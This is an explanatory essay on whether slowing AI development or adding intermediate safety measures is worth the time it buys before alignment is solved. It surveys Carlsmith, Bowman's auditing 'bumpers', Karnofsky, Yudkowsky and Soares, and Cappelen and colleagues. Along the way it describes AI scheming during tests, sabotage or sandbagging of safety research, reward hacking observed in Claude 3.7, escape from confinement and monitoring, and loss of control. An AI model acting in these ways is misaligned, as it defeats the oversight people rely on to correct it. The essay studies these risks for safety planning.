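# Delay as a safety strategy: whether buying time is worthwhile before AI alignment is solved

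## What it means to buy time before alignment is solved

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers have techniques that work tolerably on present systems, but they lack full alignment, a reliable method that would work for AI systems of any capability, including those far more capable than people. Meanwhile, companies keep building more capable systems. Much safety work therefore aims only to keep the systems of the next few years from causing a disaster while alignment research continues. Slowing development would serve the same purpose. Both approaches buy time, but people who agree that alignment is unsolved disagree about whether that time is worth having.

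Alignment is difficult partly because of how developers make AI systems. They train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, by rewarding the outputs that people or automated graders prefer, rather than writing the system's aims down as instructions. Whatever aims the system ends up with are a by-product of this training, and nobody can yet reliably work them out from the numbers. When graders mistakenly prefer a bad output, training rewards it. A system that recognises a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards, a form of what researchers call scheming. The procedure also depends on human judgement, which fails once the system's work is too hard for people to check. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who has written a series of essays called *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, treats the problem's difficulty as an undiscovered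 fact of nature that depends, for example, on which kinds of training produce scheming by default. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, though he does not assume so.

The main catastrophe at issue is loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot correct them or switch them off. In the worst case, as Carlsmith puts it in a later essay of the series, humanity would end up dead or disempowered. The second is misuse, in which a person or group uses a capable AI for a destructive purpose, such as making a biological weapon. Aligning the AI with its user's intentions does not prevent misuse, so protection has to come from systems that refuse, limits on access, or defences elsewhere in society. Carlsmith sets misuse aside in his essay, but he guesses that counting such dangers would strengthen the case for slowing down. He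 makes an exception for the danger that AI concentrates power in few hands, since some ways of slowing AI could make that worse.

### Raising the threshold and slowing the approach

Carlsmith simplifies the problem by placing AI systems on a single scale of power. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built or released so far, and a "safety range", which extends up to the most powerful system it could build and release safely. The catastrophe threshold lies just past the end of the safety range, at the level of capability where a catastrophe becomes possible with the protections then in place. People can postpone the moment when the frontier reaches this threshold by raising the threshold or by moving the frontier more slowly.

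Intermediate safety measures raise the threshold. They lower risk up to some level of capability without achieving full alignment. The most familiar is safety training, in which developers reward a model for refusing dangerous requests and staying within its instructions. In monitoring, a person or another AI system follows what a model does and stops it when it does something suspicious. Security measures confine a model to the computers its developer has assigned to it and keep thieves from copying it and stripping out its protections. Stronger public defences work outside the company. If hospitals can detect an outbreak early and software firms repair their flaws quickly, an AI of a given capability can do less damage, so the threshold rises without any change to the AI itself.

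Each of these measures works only up to some level of AI capability. A watcher that cannot follow the reasoning of the system it watches will miss things, and a confined system may become capable enough to escape. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the later debate, distinguished methods that limit what an AI can do from methods that shape what it wants. He regarded the limits as a temporary aid because people would eventually have to get a superhuman AI's motives right, unless they meant to keep it locked up forever. Carlsmith gives the limits somewhat more credit. He thinks people can live with one another's imperfect motives largely because society restricts what any individual can do. But these restrictions work because no individual has the power to take over, and a superhuman AI might have that power.

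The other way to buy time is capability restraint, Carlsmith's term for deliberately slowing, pausing or limiting the development of more capable AI. It leaves the threshold where it is. A company may stop training larger models for some months. A government may cap the computing power ("compute") that goes into a single model, or several governments may agree on a cap and inspect one another's data centres. A company may also finish a model and delay its release. Delaying release counts as restraint because Carlsmith's threshold depends on what people allow a system to do as well as what it can do, and an unreleased model has little reach.

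A leading developer can hold back on its own by doing what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", which means using its advantage over rivals for safety work instead of further progress. This buys at most the catch-up time, the period a rival needs to reach the level at which the leader paused. A developer can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind, but the companies still racing continue to pose the danger. Collective restraint, through agreements or regulation, avoids both problems but is much harder to arrange, especially between countries.

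Safety progress and restraint both depend on risk evaluation, meaning tests and forecasts of how capable AI systems are and how much protection they have. Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave whose walls carry patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until it has melted, and risk evaluation is the flashlight they need to see where the slime is.

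### The arithmetic of time left

In the simplest case a single division gives the time that remains:

time left = (catastrophe threshold − present capability) ÷ growth in capability per year

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Epoch therefore combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

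The best score currently grows by 14 to 15 points a year. The lower figure comes from Epoch AI's analysis of data up to 1 September 2026 and covers the period since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by only about 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after it, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 18 for the later rate. As an example of a five-point gain, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December 2025, five points above GPT-5, which came out four months earlier.

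Suppose the best system is at 165, roughly the value of Epoch's trend line at the end of August 2026, and the catastrophe threshold is 180, which is an invented number. Suppose also that an intermediate measure, such as better monitoring, raises the threshold by five points, and that restraint could slow growth from 15 points a year to 7.5.

| Case | Calculation | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 ÷ 15 | 12 months |
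| Threshold raised by 5 points | 20 ÷ 15 | 16 months |
| Growth halved | 15 ÷ 7.5 | 24 months |
| Both | 20 ÷ 7.5 | 32 months |

The measure adds four months at full speed and eight at half speed, because capability then takes twice as long to cover the extra five points. (At 14 points a year, it adds a little over four months and between eight and nine.) The two approaches therefore reinforce each other. Together they add 20 months to the original 12, while their separate gains of 4 and 12 months total only 16.

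Raising the threshold by five points adds four months whether the danger begins at 180 or at 250, as long as capability has not already passed the threshold. This is useful because nobody knows where the threshold is. Slowing growth adds more time the further away the threshold is. Halving the rate doubles the remaining time, which adds a year when the threshold is 15 points away but less than two and a half months when it is 3 points away. A complete pause adds its own length whatever the distance, provided that development then resumes at the old rate from the old level.

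If safety work raises the threshold every year, rather than once, the time bought depends on how much faster capability rises than the threshold. With capability rising by 15 points a year and the threshold by 5, a 15-point gap takes 18 months to close instead of 12. If the threshold rose as fast as capability, the frontier would never reach it, which is what Carlsmith has in mind when he says the main game is to keep the frontier within the safety range. The threshold can also fall while capability keeps rising, for example when users discover phrasings that get round a model's safety training.

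### How far to trust the numbers

Even the best-measured term in the division has an uncertainty larger than the effect of the measure in the example. The highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That range spans about six and a half points, or more than five months of progress at the current rate.

No one has measured the threshold at which AI becomes dangerous. Carlsmith notes that someone who thinks alignment is easy might set it very high, and that someone who thinks AI development is safe by default would set none. He also notes that a single threshold oversimplifies the danger, because risk can rise gradually and AI misbehavior can range from a nuisance to the end of humanity. A developer's claim to have bought four months may therefore be correct and still leave open whether the danger is one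 year away or twenty, or whether the developer has already passed the threshold.

AI models also have many separate capabilities, which grow at different speeds. A model may be superb at mathematics and poor at laboratory biology, and a threshold for biological weapons depends on the biology. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, an index built from a coding test called WeirdML V2, rose at a steady rate throughout. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not concentrated on such conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. To account for uneven capabilities, Carlsmith replaces the single capability scale with a space of many dimensions, some regions of which are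 unsafe. Buying time still makes sense in this model, but one intervention may delay some dangers by a year and others by only a week.

Epoch concedes that the factor its index tracks is hard to interpret. The index's points have no natural size, so five points at 130 need not be the same increase in ability as five points at 165. Epoch also changed how it computes the index in November 2026. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says one reason was to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, soon raised a problem with how the new version handles perfect scores. The rates of 14 and 15 points a year predate this change. They are good enough to show that a modest safety measure is worth months at the present pace, but not to support a more exact conclusion.

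### The risk of the transition and the risk of waiting

Waiting also carries risk. In his book, Bostrom distinguishes "step risks" from "state risks". A step risk comes from a single transition and ends once the transition is complete. The transition risk of AI, which is the risk of catastrophe from building and releasing superhuman AI, is a step risk. A state risk lasts as long as people remain in a given condition, so the total grows over time. Background risk, the risk from causes other than AI, is a state risk. Every year without superhuman AI carries some chance of nuclear war or a natural pandemic, which a safe superhuman AI might have helped prevent.

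A delay increases exposure to background risk in the hope of lowering the transition risk. If the background risk of catastrophe were 0.1 per cent a year (another invented figure), a delay of four months would add about 0.03 percentage points of background risk, and a delay of ten years about 1 percentage point. Counting only these two risks, a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the transition risk by more than it adds in background risk. A delay that changes nothing else is not worthwhile, because it adds background risk and leaves the transition risk as large as before.

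Bostrom thought the background risk was small by comparison. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, gives this as a main reason he considered faster progress in computer hardware probably bad, because it brings the dangerous step closer and leaves less time to understand it. He made this judgment from what he calls the impersonal perspective, in which it does not matter whether the people who benefit are alive yet. Faster progress looks better from the standpoint of people now living, because many of them will die within the century and advanced technology might save them.

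The notes also record an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who doubted that the background risk is so low. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading out from any of them. Some step between a lifeless star and such a civilisation must stop almost everyone, and this step is called the Great Filter. If it lies ahead of humanity, we probably face some danger. Runaway AI of the kind Bostrom describes is a poor candidate, since an AI that colonised space would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. Other dangers, including unknown ones, would then deserve more weight, and waiting would be riskier. This is a weak argument for haste, because the hard step may just as well be the origin of life, which is behind us, and placing it in the future requires a disputed way of reasoning from our own existence.

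What a delay achieves depends on how people use it. Carlsmith classes a global pause as a "waystation", a milestone that still needs a route onward. The route may lead to what he calls "victory", in which people avoid loss of control and gain the main benefits of superhuman AI, or to a "costly non-failure", in which they stay safe by giving up some of those benefits. The extra time might go to human researchers or to automated alignment research, which is done largely by AI systems. Carlsmith expects a great deal from automated research because human researchers are scarce and slow, but he points out that the AI systems would need time too. Anyone who proposes to buy time therefore has to answer whether somebody will use it to make the eventual transition safer.

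A measure that buys time can also have side effects that cancel the gain. Better protection could prevent warning incidents, the limited and survivable AI failures that could prompt people to fix a problem or stop. It could also make AI safer to sell, which would attract money that speeds up development. During a pause, unused computing power or know-how can build up (an "overhang") and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. In the division above, a measure that adds five points to the threshold but also raises growth from 15 to 20 points a year leaves the time available unchanged at 12 months.

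## The case for measures that only postpone the danger

Making each new generation of AI safe takes time. If developers build the next generation before finishing that work, they may lose control of it however good their researchers are. Carlsmith considers this the basic case for slowing down, and it also supports intermediate measures. He complains that critics of restraint often avoid it. A critic may deny that advanced AI could ever kill or disempower humanity, but one who accepts that humanity would need a slowdown to survive in some realistic futures, and still rules one out, is in effect planning for everyone to die in those futures.

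Carlsmith argues that although people cannot change how hard alignment is, they can raise the level of difficulty that civilisation could survive. A partial measure is therefore useful if it lets people survive more cases, even if it does not guarantee safety in all of them. He warns that developers who insist on provably safe systems may neglect ordinary measures that would have helped more.

Suppose alignment needs two, five or twenty years of research, each equally likely, and AI capability will reach the catastrophe threshold in three years. Humanity then has a one in three chance of surviving. A two-year delay raises this to two in three. A further two-year delay adds nothing, because the remaining case needs twenty years of research and humanity would have only seven. The value of a modest delay therefore depends heavily on how hard one expects alignment to be.

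### How one generation of AI could help secure the next

In Carlsmith's cave, the lamp stands for safety progress, the flashlight for risk evaluation, and the ability to stand still for capability restraint. He calls these the three "security factors". Developers depend on one another for all three, since published research, shared tests and government rules affect every company. Carlsmith sees the general health of a civilisation as underlying the three factors, including its institutions, education and ability to settle conflicts.

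Automated alignment research, in which Carlsmith places much of his hope, would work like a relay:

1. Developers make the present generation of AI safe enough to use, with methods that would fail on a far more capable system.
2. They set many copies of it to work on alignment research, on tests for dangerous behaviour and on security.
3. The results raise the catastrophe threshold, so that developers can build the next generation at a tolerable risk.
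4. That generation takes over the research and the cycle repeats. Whenever the threshold has not risen far enough, developers wait.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith explains why he thinks automating this research is necessary. AI systems can help build more capable AI systems, which then speed up the same work. They can also help make AI safer, which lets people use more capable systems for further safety work. He most fears that the first feedback loop will take off while the second still depends on a small number of human researchers.

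In 2022 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, called his main intermediate goal a minimum viable product for alignment, meaning AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building this automated researcher cannot be harder than building an aligned superhuman AI, which could do all of that research too. So if people could solve alignment unaided, they could also build the automated researcher, and would probably finish sooner with its help. They might be able to build it even if they could not solve alignment on their own.

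Someone will probably have a system with the necessary ability before a catastrophe happens. Carlsmith expects any AI capable of taking control from humanity to be capable of expert alignment research as well, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for its own purposes. Intermediate measures can lengthen the period in which people can use such a system. With good monitoring and confinement, a developer can get research out of an AI it does not fully trust while denying it the means to do catastrophic harm. Carlsmith calls this combination a "sweet spot". It gives weak protections a purpose beyond preventing accidents, since they make the research that would replace them possible. (Critics reply that a failure postponed in this way will involve a more capable system and do more damage.)

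Alignment research done by AIs might still be bad. Carlsmith says people can judge work by its result or by how it was produced. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because physicists wrote it in good faith. People have less evidence of good faith from an AI, so they have to rely more on checking its results, which is easiest when an experiment or a formal proof can settle the matter. He therefore wants to automate experimental alignment research first and use it to improve the methods for judging what he calls conceptual research, which people can mostly judge only by thinking about it.

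Scheming makes an AI's research much harder to check, because an AI that wants power might sabotage the work or deliberately do it badly. Developers could avoid the problem by using systems that do not pursue long-term goals, or look for scheming and train it away. As a temporary last resort, they could use systems that may be scheming, but only for work that people can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and says that anyone heading towards it should first look for a different plan, such as capability restraint.

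Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that honest automated researchers could also mislead people. The plan they criticise begins with AI agents that write code, run experiments and design tests, and that their developers have confirmed are not scheming. But alignment research also includes many fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the agents could make unnoticed mistakes in these tasks and produce a convincing safety assessment for a misaligned system.

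A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* raises a related worry, that capability research may be easier to automate. It has objective measures of success, such as revenue, whereas alignment ultimately depends on fallible human judgement. Researchers can also recover from a failed capability experiment and try again. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies have a commercial reason to work on checking AI's output, because they want AI to do many kinds of science that are hard to check. He concedes that capability research might speed up before this work produces results.

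If capability research is easier to automate than safety research, the relay still requires restraint, because each generation may speed up capability progress before it improves safety methods. Carlsmith says that a frantic burst of automated alignment research during an explosion in AI capabilities would be extremely dangerous. He adds that even with a trustworthy automated researcher, the plan could fail for lack of time, computing power, money or staff.

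### Catching mistakes instead of preventing them

Before the relay can start, developers need automated researchers they can trust, and they may need them before anyone understands alignment well. In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a way to get them. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman assumes developers will sometimes produce a misaligned model, and his proposal aims to ensure they notice in time to correct it.

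The developer trains a model with ordinary methods and audits it several times during training. The auditors combine many techniques, such as examining the network's internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a sign of misalignment, researchers look for the cause, return to an earlier version of the model, change the training and try again. Once a model passes, the developer releases it but keeps monitoring it. If a new warning sign appears, researchers look for the cause again. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer changes plans and tries to explain why alignment looks intractable.

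Anthropic had already done a small version of this. While training Claude 3.7, it found through evaluations that the model was reward hacking on programming tasks, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. Adjusting the training partly fixed the problem.

Bowman is betting that some known technique would expose any early human-level system misaligned enough to do irreversible harm. He also thinks present training methods can align early human-level systems reasonably well, though they can fail. A theory good enough to predict those failures is, in his view, unlikely to arrive in time. He acknowledges that developers who take this approach mostly give up on making a confident, principled argument that a model is safe.

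No single check in this plan is reliable, so the plan needs several that fail for different reasons. Suppose each of six checks independently misses half of all misaligned models. One misaligned model in 64 then passes all six. If every attempt produces a misaligned model, the chance that at least one gets through in ten attempts is about 15 per cent. With only two such checks, the chance is 58 per cent after three attempts. If each of the six missed only one in ten, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent even after a thousand attempts.

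These invented figures illustrate a limitation that Bowman describes. Each round of catching, retraining and testing selects slightly for models that can pass the tests. He thinks a developer with excellent and varied checks might repeat the loop thousands of times without much damage, but one with only two or three checks could fail after a handful of rounds. The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the checks are independent. An AI that understood how its developers test for misalignment might get past several checks with the same trick. Bowman therefore wants colleagues to build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past the full set of checks.

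He expects the method to break down once AI systems are much better than people at reasoning, particularly about AI safety. By then, he hopes, developers will have human-level automated researchers to help find new methods. Bumpers are therefore a plan for the early period, and their success depends on having another source of safety before AI systems become too capable for them. They may also be slow and expensive, because a developer may have to discard large parts of a training run. Competitors and regulators would have to leave the developer enough time to do so.

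*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also favours defence in depth, meaning several layers of imperfect protection, but expects less from a discovery by an AI scientist. It argues that safety needs a great deal of work on infrastructure before and after release, and that no single brilliant idea will replace this work. If that is right, automated researchers would mostly be useful as a large, fast workforce. Developers could benefit from them without waiting for a breakthrough, but would have to redo the work as systems changed.

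Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, divides the problem similarly in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. In the first phase, developers have to make AI systems of roughly human ability safe. In the second, people have to keep anyone else from releasing dangerous systems, and can use the safe ones to help. He hopes that careful developers could steadily widen a small lead by using their AI systems to work on alignment, look for evidence of danger and develop ways to monitor other projects.

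Karnofsky prefers the word "playbook" to "plan" because he does not think every part has to succeed. He recommends alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. Each can help a little if it goes modestly well, even if the others go badly. A careful company with a lead of several months, for example, could use that time to do a huge amount of automated alignment research. Similarly, if good security means a rival needs months to steal a model, those months are available for safety work.

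He thinks AI could plausibly go from human-level to far more capable within months. But a rapid increase in the number of human-level AI workers would be easier to manage than a rapid increase in what each one can do, because developers could keep using methods that work at the human level.

Standards and careful companies can also make matters worse. Karnofsky worries that standards might slow cautious companies while reckless ones overtake them, and he regards helping an AI company as the riskiest item on his list. He discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and holds significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Carlsmith and Bowman work at Anthropic. All three have ties to a company whose strategy is to keep building advanced AI carefully, and their plans allow for such a company. These ties are a reason to scrutinize the assumption that a careful developer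 can use its time well while competing, though they do not refute the arguments.

### What people could do with the time

A delay is useful only if it is long enough for what people intend to do with it. Carlsmith compares several uses in an appendix to his essay on restraint. He gives few firm durations, but the uses differ greatly in how much time they require.

| Use of the time | How much it needs | What the delay must allow |
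|---|---|---|
| Alignment research by people | A very long time if the problem is hard | Research on existing AI systems |
| Automated alignment research | Probably the least calendar time | Capable AI systems and enough computing power to run them |
| Biological enhancement of human intelligence | Probably more than a decade | Biological research, then time for the enhanced people to work |
| Whole brain emulation | Probably longer than building automated researchers, even with AI help | Neuroscience, AI assistance and computing power for the emulations |
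| Better institutions and preparation | No estimate | Time for political and social change |

Supporters of biological enhancement hope that people with enhanced intelligence could solve alignment and would keep roughly human motives, which nobody knows how to give an AI. But scientists would first have to invent the methods, create people with the enhancements and wait for those people to do the research. The enhanced researchers would still think at the speed of a biological brain, and some of them might seek power.

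Whole brain emulation would avoid the limit on speed. Scientists would copy the working structure of a human brain into a computer, where it could run faster and in many copies. Carlsmith thinks this is still far away, although recent progress has made the field more optimistic. He cites a 2025 estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large increase in effort might shorten the wait considerably. AI systems could shorten it further, but scientists would still need to run slow physical experiments on brains.

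Governments might also use a delay to prepare for advanced AI in other ways, or to make the delay easier to enforce. Some people would like society to improve its collective decisions before choosing whether to build superhuman AI at all. Carlsmith thinks that never building it would be a serious mistake, and he doubts that this will be an option, because no restriction is likely to hold forever.

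How the extra time will be used also affects which restrictions make sense. A ban on all advanced AI would stop the systems that automated alignment research depends on, so Carlsmith prefers rules that permit safety research and let developers continue if they meet new requirements at each level of capability. He guesses that a large coalition of countries could prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling computing power. That might be long enough for a lot of automated research, but it is probably too short for biological enhancement. He also expects the first years to be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries early.

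### Whether researchers should stop researching to buy time

On 5 November 2022, Akash Wasil, Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They recommended that roughly 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers work on buying time, and estimated that about 20 per cent were doing so. They argued that a one-year delay gives every alignment researcher another year, whereas a person who does research adds only one person's work.

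They proposed several activities in a follow-up, *Ways to buy time*. Researchers could demonstrate failures in real AI systems, find flaws in the alignment methods that companies planned to use, or explain the danger to the people building advanced AI. Researchers could also design tests that might persuade a company to delay a release. One example they gave was a project led by Beth Barnes that later became METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. They thought few people could make major discoveries in alignment, but many more could do this kind of work competently.

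The next day a forum user called Linch objected that alignment researchers were too few to make a difference. Linch guessed that about 300 people were doing alignment research and perhaps 30,000 were advancing AI capabilities. On those numbers, trying to buy time would be about 100 times less efficient on average than alignment research, unless a person had an unusual advantage at buying time. Both counts were rough estimates from 2022. Another commenter suggested that perhaps 30 people were doing alignment research at the frontier against 3,000 in capabilities, which gives the same ratio.

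A short calculation combines the two arguments. If 300 people do equally productive alignment research and ten years remain, someone who leaves research for all ten years has to delay dangerous AI by ten years divided by 300, or about 12 days, to make up for the lost work. If progress in capabilities depends equally on 30,000 people, cancelling one person's work for ten years delays dangerous AI by only about three hours. The person who left research would therefore have to cancel the work of 100 developers to make up for leaving, which matches Linch's ratio.

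Linch's objection is therefore strong against attempts to persuade developers one at a time. It is weaker against a test or standard that makes a whole company wait, because the effect of such a measure does not depend on how many people its designers have persuaded individually. In the example, a test would make up for one researcher's ten years if it delayed every leading company by two weeks, but it would achieve nothing if companies ignored it.

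Moving half of a field is also different from moving one person, because fewer researchers remain to use the extra time. If the share doing research fell from 80 to 50 per cent and everyone were equally productive, the remaining time would have to grow by 60 per cent to keep total research the same. With ten years left, that means a six-year delay. Wasil, Jimenez and Larsen could answer that their proposal was aimed at people without promising research ideas, so the field would lose a much smaller share of its research than of its researchers. They roughly calculated that an hour spent on buying time would yield between 1.5 and 5 hours of research of equal quality, although they were still revising the estimate.

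*Ways to buy time* acknowledges that badly executed outreach could do harm, for example by losing the respect of AI developers or confusing them about the danger. One commenter thought that about half of the paper's suggestions would be harmful if done poorly, and that safety teams inside the companies were better placed to do the other half. The case for buying time does not imply that everyone who cares about AI safety should try to do it.

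### Whether the lessons will carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject the relay for a more basic reason. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they accept that researchers can learn a lot from weak AI systems. But they argue that the first system powerful enough to defeat humanity will differ from those in many important ways. People would have to foresee the differences and deal with them beforehand, because they would have no chance to correct a mistake with that system. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be very hard even in a mature science, and they compare the present state of alignment to alchemy.

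Their argument does not depend on AI becoming superhuman overnight, so gradual development would not reassure them. Good behaviour most of the time would not reassure them either, because an AI could act well in 95 per cent of present situations for reasons that give no protection once it can do as it likes. They accept that a carefully designed AI could tolerate some design errors, but only if its makers understood what they were doing.

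In the example with two, five and twenty years of research, this view puts almost all the probability on twenty years or more, so a few years gained through better monitoring would change very little. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt long enough to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable people can work on alignment. They object to short delays and to the research that others would do during them, but they favor more restraint than Carlsmith does.

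In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that people cannot safely test whether an AI would refuse an opportunity to take over, because a real test would have to give it one. But he thinks that aligning AIs in stages reduces how far developers must extrapolate from what they have learned. After learning from today's systems, they next need to align an automated researcher of about expert human ability rather than a superhuman AI. That researcher may have no realistic way of taking over, and developers can correct many of the mistakes they make with it. Automated researchers can then study the following step.

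Someone still has to build the first system that could win eventually. If the automated researchers share a mistaken assumption with the people who trained them, many small steps could lead to the same failure as one large one, so the relay helps only if research along the way finds such errors. Carlsmith is hopeful because experiments have often produced deep understanding in other sciences. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith agrees that building a safe superhuman AI probably requires deep understanding, but he doubts that this understanding has to come from humans or be reached without experiments.

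In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a direct reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith also disputes how much alignment a safe AI needs. He argues that an AI pursuing its own long-term vision of the future would need very good values, because it would act on them whatever people wanted. But an AI that follows instructions and accepts correction could have strange motives and still be safe, if it reliably refused to go rogue in the situations it met.

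That is a smaller demand, but Carlsmith does not claim that anyone knows how to meet it. An AI with a long-term aim might look for a route to power that its other principles don't forbid, or fake good behaviour during training. Even an honest AI's good behaviour has to carry over from training to the first situation in which a failure would be fatal, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress.

A long halt would not remove that situation either. Carlsmith points out that if the enhanced researchers eventually had to work on real AI systems, they would face the same questions about how to test them and when to proceed. They would presumably answer those questions better, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want such researchers. But Carlsmith doubts whether the halt could last that long, because many groups might develop AI in secret and a new government could easily abandon an agreement. He agrees that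 someone highly confident that humanity will survive only after a ban of several decades should put most of their effort into winning one, but he thinks nobody has good grounds for that much confidence.

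## The argument that postponed failures are worse failures

Yudkowsky and Soares think a short delay would achieve too little. Another objection is that some delays do harm. If an AI system is going to fail anyway, postponing the failure gives developers time to make the system more capable, so it will do more damage when it fails. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) develop this argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They accept that AI threatens humanity's existence and conclude that some of the work meant to protect people increases the danger.

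Cappelen and colleagues published the paper in *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025. They present the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone wants to accept. Anyone who supports AI safety work has to say which step is wrong.

### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen and colleagues describe a rock climber who starts a climb that an onlooker is certain she cannot finish. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling. Without it she will fall soon and break a few bones, but with it she may fall from a height that kills her. They say that giving her the chalk would be irresponsible.

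The climber's height stands for the power of an AI system, and the chalk for a safety measure. In the earlier example, better monitoring delayed failure by four months, but the system that eventually failed would also be five points more capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raising the catastrophe threshold always means that failure comes later and involves a more capable system.

In the simplest version of the argument, everything is certain: the climber will fall, a higher fall is worse, and the chalk will make her fall from higher up. Cappelen and colleagues then relax this. If spikes and pillows lie scattered on the ground, a high fall may turn out better than a low one, but it is still worse on average, which is all the argument needs. The resulting "non-deterministic" version has four premises:

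1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect the world to turn out.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt the safety measure.
4. Common Decency: we should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not adopt the measure. Despite its name, this version of the argument assumes that the failure will happen, and the only uncertainty is how much harm it does and how long the measure postpones it.

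Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. This makes the first premise easier to accept than the word "Armageddon" suggests, because someone can expect AI to cause a disaster of that size and still expect humanity to survive it and solve alignment. The definition also leaves out smaller accidents, such as a malfunction that killed 500 people, so people might learn from several of these before the first "failure".

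They say other definitions would work too, but that the choice is delicate. Their own example of a climber has a problem because they define her failure as a fall to the ground that kills her. A fatal fall from forty feet leaves her no worse off than one from twenty, so she loses nothing by climbing higher under this definition.

The argument does not apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous over time, and locking doors does not make burglars more powerful. Aircraft are a harder case, because maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aeroplanes, whose crashes kill more people. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the benefits of air travel outweigh this harm, but they would be more worried if manufacturers were working towards a vehicle that carried millions.

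### Safety that improves faster than danger

One reply is to deny Certain Failure. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply optimism, but they argue that it takes more than believing safety measures will make disasters rarer. If disasters are rarer, AI has more time to grow powerful before the next one. The optimist has to show that safety can improve faster than danger grows. If the harm AI could do has no upper limit, safety would have to come arbitrarily close to perfection.

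They give three reasons to doubt that it can. The first, "bottlenecking", is that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a physical switch that cuts the power, which limits how reliable the safeguard can be. The second, the "perfection barrier", is that each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while doing damage requires no comparable precision. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye is harder again.

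The third reason, "equilibrium fluctuation", is that random swings will sometimes put danger ahead of safety, even if the two stay evenly matched on average. This is a response to optimists who might argue that more capable AI will also be better at safety work, as in the relay where each generation of AI helps to secure the next. Cappelen and colleagues compare the situation to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually have the advantage, but losing it once is enough for a disaster, which will be worse if it happens later, when Luthor is stronger.

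These are good reasons to expect failure over a long period, but they do not make it certain. If the chance of failure were 0.1 per cent every year, people would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 years without one, and failure would become practically certain over a long enough period. But if the chance started at 1 per cent a year and shrank by a tenth each year, the chance of never having a failure would be about 90 per cent, although no year would be perfectly safe. The optimist therefore needs the risk to fall steadily, but does not need it to reach zero. Equilibrium fluctuation is the most serious threat to this, because large enough swings would keep interrupting the decline.

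The optimist's task is also easier if safeguards only need to last until researchers achieve full alignment. A confinement method that would probably fail within a century may be good enough for five years. Carlsmith can make this reply, but it is not much use to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think researchers are much further from a solution.

Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who admits that success is very unlikely but thinks a small chance of an AI utopia justifies the attempt. They reply that success is getting harder to achieve and the consequences of failure are getting worse, so the likely damage outweighs the hoped-for benefit.

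### Softening the fall

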